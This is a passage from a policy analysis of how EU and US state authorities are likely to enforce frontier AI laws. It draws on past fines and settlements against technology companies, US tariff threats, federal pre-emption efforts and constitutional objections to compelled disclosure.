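There have been no penalties yet under the frontier AI rules, so the best evidence of how far the Commission and the attorneys general will go is their cases against large technology companies under other laws. Several of those cases concerned Google and Meta, which also develop frontier models. The US government has threatened the EU with tariffs over its fines and is trying to override the states' AI laws.

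### Fines under three EU laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how "gatekeepers", the companies that run the most important platforms, treat rivals and business customers, and allows fines of up to 10 percent. The Commission enforces both laws against the largest companies. National authorities enforce the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4 percent.

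The table lists the main fines. The shares of the maximum are estimates based on the turnover of the whole corporate group.

| Law | Company and date | Fine | Share of maximum | Opening to decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | X, December 2025 | €120 million | Disputed | 24 months | Filed February 2026 |
| DSA | Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | 6–7% | 19 months | None known |
| DSA | AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | 7–8% | 28 months | Planned |
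| DMA | Apple, April 2025 | €500 million | 1.5% | 13 months | Filed |
| DMA | Meta, April 2025 | €200 million | 1.4% | 13 months | Filed |
| DMA | Google (search), July 2026 | €460 million | 1.3% | 28 months | None known |
| DMA | Google (app store), July 2026 | €430 million | 1.2% | 28 months | None known |
| GDPR | Amazon, July 2021 | €746 million | 6% | 38 months from complaint | Annulled March 2026 |
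| GDPR | Meta, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | 28% | 33 months | Filed |
| GDPR | TikTok, May 2025 | €530 million | 10% | 43 months | Filed |

The Commission fines large companies, and it imposed three of these fines within four days in July 2026. But most were a small fraction of the legal maximum. Google's two fines totalled about $1 billion, which is roughly 22 hours of revenue for its parent company, Alphabet. One was for favouring its own services in search results, and the other was for restricting how app developers advertise cheaper offers elsewhere.

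X may be an exception. The company is private, but press reports put its annual revenue at $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The fine was around 80 to 95 percent of the maximum if only that revenue counted, and a much smaller share if the turnover of related companies counted too. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* lists X, xAI Holdings and Elon Musk as targets of the fine, so the Commission was evidently willing to look beyond the company that runs the platform.

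The figures are low partly because the laws are new. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission treated the DSA's novelty as a mitigating factor when it set AliExpress's fine. Under the EU's much older competition law, the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion in September 2025 over advertising technology, roughly 10 percent of the maximum. The AI Act is newer than the DSA, so the first developer to face a fine will probably ask for the same leniency.

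If the Commission fined OpenAI 7 percent of the AI Act's maximum fine, about the rate for the two Chinese marketplaces, OpenAI would owe $84 million on a turnover of $40 billion. OpenAI gained almost exactly that much in the invented example of a model released a month early, so a fine of that size would deter only if it were nearly certain. At the rate for Google's DMA fines, OpenAI would owe about $15 million.

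### How long the Commission takes

The Commission's own cases in the table took between 13 and 28 months. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2027 and works at the same pace, it will reach a decision between February 2028 and May 2029. This estimate may be optimistic, because the table includes only cases that have ended. The Commission opened a DSA case against Meta in April 2024 and did not reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta has yet to reply to those findings.

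Appeals add years to the process. X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*, and no ruling is known. AliExpress told the German broadcaster DW that it also planned to appeal. Amazon's fine was annulled nearly five years after it was imposed, which shows that a company can gain a good deal by waiting.

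Companies sometimes change their conduct before a case ends. Google had started testing changes to its search results and had revised its terms for app developers by the time the Commission fined it, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission called the changes good or substantial progress but still had to assess whether they were enough. Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalty payments, which the Commission appears unable to impose on model providers. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the result "product degradation", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

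AliExpress settled most of its case. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company on matters such as advertising transparency, and continued only with the two complaints they did not cover. The AI Act has a similar procedure, so a developer might also settle part of a case and contest the rest.

The record also supports central enforcement. PPC Land reports that Germany's national DSA authority opened proceedings on 1.3 percent of complaints in its first full year and issued no fines. The GDPR cases in the table, all handled by national authorities, took longer than any of the Commission's cases.

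### What the states have recovered

Texas, which has no frontier AI law, has obtained the largest state recoveries from technology companies. It sued Meta in February 2022 for using facial recognition on photographs without consent, and Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle Texas lawsuits about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data.

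The last column shows how many violations at the highest penalty would add up to the sum in each case. A share of the statutory maximum would mean little, because no court counted the violations in most of these cases.

| State and company | Date | Amount | Time taken | Equivalent number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Meta | July 2024 | $1.4 billion | 29 months from lawsuit | 56,000 at $25,000 |
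| Texas, Google | May 2025 | $1.375 billion | 39 months from first lawsuit | 55,000 at $25,000 |
| 40 states, Google | November 2022 | $391.5 million | About 4 years from investigation | Penalties vary by state |
| New Mexico, Meta (jury verdict) | March 2026 | $375 million | 27 months from lawsuit | 75,000 at $5,000 |
| California, Google | September 2023 | $93 million | Several years | 37,200 at $2,500 |
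| California, Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Not public | 620 at $2,500 |
| California, Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | About 14 months from investigation | 480 at $2,500 |
| California, DoorDash | February 2024 | $375,000 | Not public | 150 at $2,500 |

Texas alone settled with Meta for seven times the Commission's DMA fine, before converting currencies, and slightly more than the record GDPR fine. The settlement was still far below the maximum Meta theoretically faced, which would have been $25 billion if Texas had proved one violation for each of a million residents.

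The last three cases in the table fall under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. They concerned fairly narrow failures, such as sharing customers' data without letting them opt out, and involved companies smaller than Google or Meta. California's $93 million settlement with Google over location tracking was based on the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law.

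Cases under SB 53 will probably resemble the privacy settlements more than the Texas ones. Only a handful of violations are likely to count, so a developer would have little reason to offer more than a few million dollars to settle.

Every state case in the table except New Mexico's ended in a settlement, which shows what the company was willing to pay to avoid a trial. In the deterrence model, that amount gives some indication of the company's own estimate of the penalty multiplied by the chance of losing. Meta's lawyers presumably thought a Texas jury could cost the company well over $1.4 billion. A fine reflects what a regulator thinks a company deserves to pay, and judges may later disagree. A company that settles gives up its appeal, so the money is far more certain than most of the fines in the EU table.

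However, a settlement leaves the law unclear. Meta and Google admitted no wrongdoing in their Texas settlements, and no judge decided what counts as a violation. Google said its deal did not require new product changes because it had already changed the policies at issue. A company may also settle a weak case against it because a trial would be expensive or embarrassing.

The New Mexico verdict is useful evidence that an attorney general in a small state can use an old, general consumer law to take one of the world's largest companies to trial and win. The state accused Meta of misleading families about how safe its platforms were for children, and the jury found thousands of violations. Meta said it would appeal.

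### American trade threats against EU enforcement

President Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened to retaliate for EU fines on American companies. His main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices the US finds unreasonable or discriminatory. According to DW, the US itself decides whether a practice meets that standard, and Trump turned to Section 301 after the Supreme Court struck down his broadest tariffs.

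Trump threatened such an investigation in September 2025 after Google's $3.5 billion fine, The Washington Times (2025) reported. That December, his officials made clear that the US would not lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU relaxed some of its digital rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). The Office of the US Trade Representative then named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). A dispute over American AI companies could therefore hurt Mistral, the EU's leading model developer and the European company the Commission most wants to succeed.

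In July 2026, the day after the Commission fined Google, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He also said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". The EU responded by seeking talks (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026).

The US Trade Representative (USTR) has apparently not published a formal notice opening that investigation. In November the USTR (2026) found against 14 economies in Section 301 cases, and *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) confirms that the EU is one of them. But those cases concern excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules.

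The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) that the DMA discriminates against American companies and that the US should retaliate. After Trump's July announcement, ITIF (2026) added that the EU had reverse-engineered the DMA's thresholds so that they overwhelmingly capture American firms. Critics could say much the same of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, since American companies develop most of the models they cover. But a threshold based on size or computing power will catch whoever is largest, regardless of nationality, and the Commission's biggest DSA fine so far went to a Chinese company.

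The EU exported a little over €500 billion of goods to the US in 2024. One extra percentage point of US tariff on those goods would cost about €5 billion a year, although American importers would bear part of it. That is around 15 times the maximum AI Act fine OpenAI could face based on its 2025 turnover. A commissioner who considered only Europe's economic interest might well decide that no fine on a frontier developer was worth the risk of higher tariffs.

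So far, the Commission has continued to enforce its rules. It fined X in December 2025 and Google in July 2026 despite the earlier threats, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests a month after Trump's announcement. The Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok in November (European Commission, 2026) and against Meta in December.

The pressure could affect the size and timing of fines even if it doesn't stop them. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed Google's advertising fine for several days after Šefčovič raised trade concerns. The Commission fined the two Chinese marketplaces in the table between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of group turnover, Google about 0.25 percent for two violations, and Apple and Meta about 0.15 percent each. These differences would fit a policy of treating American companies gently, but the cases involved different laws and conduct,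 and X, an American company, probably paid the largest share of its turnover.

### Europe's worry about competitiveness

Many European leaders also want lighter rules for their own reasons. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that complex regulation was holding back European technology companies. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law, and the Digital Omnibus later postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

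CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, reports that many in Brussels accept that regulation is not helping innovation. It also reports that officials privately consider the American attacks counterproductive, because no European leader wants to be seen rewriting EU law on Washington's orders.

Concern about competitiveness threatens the rules on frontier models less than the rest of the AI Act. Few European companies develop such models, and the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more power. But many European businesses build on American models and would object loudly if the Commission asked a provider to withdraw one. The concern therefore probably discourages market restrictions more than fines.

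### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In the United States, the main political danger is that the federal government will override the state laws that attorneys general enforce. Congress can pre-empt state law, which means replacing it with a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pre-empt state AI laws, in that year's defence bill, also failed.

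Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state ones.

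In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace state rules on AI development with a single national policy and create no new federal AI regulator. Existing agencies would handle AI in their own fields, with the help of industry-led standards. For catastrophic risks, this would come close to self-regulation, because no federal agency had the job of penalising a developer for a poor safety framework.

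By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the frontier laws. The Justice Department's best-known intervention came in April, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which are a different kind of law.

The Justice Department could still challenge the frontier laws in court. One likely argument is that a state may not regulate interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court made this argument harder to win by upholding a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. The frontier laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike, so the states would have a reasonable defence.

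Attorneys general of both parties have resisted pre-emption, and forty signed a letter in May 2025 opposing the proposed moratorium. Republican attorneys general in Texas and Florida have brought some of the most aggressive cases against technology companies, which makes it harder for the administration to present state enforcement as a Democratic project.

### Constitutional objections to compelled disclosure

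The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. This is a problem for the frontier AI laws because their main requirement is that developers publish documents about risk.

Courts apply a lenient test when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own product, such as a list of ingredients. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California ruled against the state in two cases of the second kind:

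- In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.
- In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and reduce the risk that children would encounter harmful material on their services.

The second decision poses the greater risk to SB 53, which also requires a frontier developer to write down its view of a danger and explain what it will do about it. Experts disagree sharply about catastrophic AI risk. However, the court objected mainly because the law in that case made companies judge other people's speech. A safety framework concerns the company's own product and procedures, such as how it protects model weights, so requiring one looks more like ordinary safety regulation.

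In an early test of AI transparency rules, xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling only partly helps SB 53, because a description of training data is more factual than a prediction about catastrophic risk.

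Even a successful challenge might leave parts of SB 53 in force. False commercial statements have no constitutional protection, so the penalty for lying about catastrophic risk would probably survive. Confidential incident reports should also be easier to defend in court than public frameworks, because they mostly state facts and do not make the company address the public.

### Which state powers would survive

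If Congress overrode the state frontier AI laws but left general consumer law alone, the attorneys general would keep most of the powers they have used. The table assumes a federal statute of that kind.

| Would survive | Would be lost |
|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law claims for unfair or fraudulent practices | Unfair Competition Law claims that rely on a violation of SB 53 |
| False advertising and public nuisance claims | Penalties of $1 million to $3 million under the frontier laws |
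| Investigative subpoenas and discovery | Mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Joint investigations with other states | Illinois audits and New York's supervisory office |
| California's general whistleblower law | The special protections in SB 53 |

The 2026 suits against OpenAI rest on the older laws, so they should be able to continue. States would lose little money, since their largest recoveries all came from those laws too. The greater loss would be information, because without mandatory frameworks and reports, attorneys general would have to learn about dangers from journalists, insiders or the companies' voluntary statements, which developers could cut back.

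The White House's March recommendations would have preserved the states' power to enforce general laws against fraud and to protect consumers and children. They also proposed that states not penalise developers for what other people do with their models. Such a rule could weaken Florida's claims about users whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to commit violence, but it would hardly affect California's suit, which concerns OpenAI's own agents.

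The effect of a federal law overriding state AI rules would depend largely on its wording. In 1992 the Supreme Court stopped attorneys general from using general consumer law against misleading air fare advertisements, because Congress had overridden state rules "relating to" airline prices. If Congress used similarly broad language about AI development, OpenAI could argue that an order to change how it tests models was in effect a state AI regulation. An attorney general could more easily defend a claim that the company had lied to its customers.

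### From shops and privacy to frontier models

The closest precedent for a frontier AI case is probably the Temu fine. The Commission penalised Temu for its risk assessment, not for selling any particular product. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based the assessment on general information about online shopping when it should have used evidence about its own service. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires companies to assess systemic risks, and a developer could fail in the same way by testing a model superficially.

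The Commission looked more closely at method in its AliExpress decision. It found that the company relied on a single indicator that did not properly measure whether its moderation worked, and that it had too few moderators for the number of listings. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) treats the failure to reduce the risks as a further breach. Officials who can find flaws in a marketplace's statistics might also find them in an AI developer's safety tests, provided they have specialists who understand the tests.

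But both cases rested on plenty of physical evidence. Independent testers bought products from Temu and found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. An evaluation under Article 92 could provide similar evidence about a model. Engineers agree on what makes a charger unsafe, but nobody has settled how much help with a cyberattack makes a model too dangerous to release.

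The violations in the state cases were easy to count, usually in the past, and simple enough for a jury to follow without a computer scientist's help. Texas could point to people whose faces Meta had scanned, and the location cases depended on whether Google kept tracking people who thought they had switched tracking off.

Texas has brought one small case over a technical claim about AI. In September 2024 it settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The attorney general alleged that the company had exaggerated its accuracy by advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. An attorney general could challenge a frontier developer's safety statistics in the same way, though a developer with far more money and better experts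 would be less likely to settle so quickly.

European regulators have little more experience with frontier developers. Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

The Hugging Face attack is more like the older cases than like the dangers legislators wrote the frontier laws to address. It had an identifiable victim, and California can compare OpenAI's public assurances with the company's internal records. If a developer released a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and nobody had yet tried, the regulator would have no victim and no count of affected users, and would have to persuade judges with test results alone.
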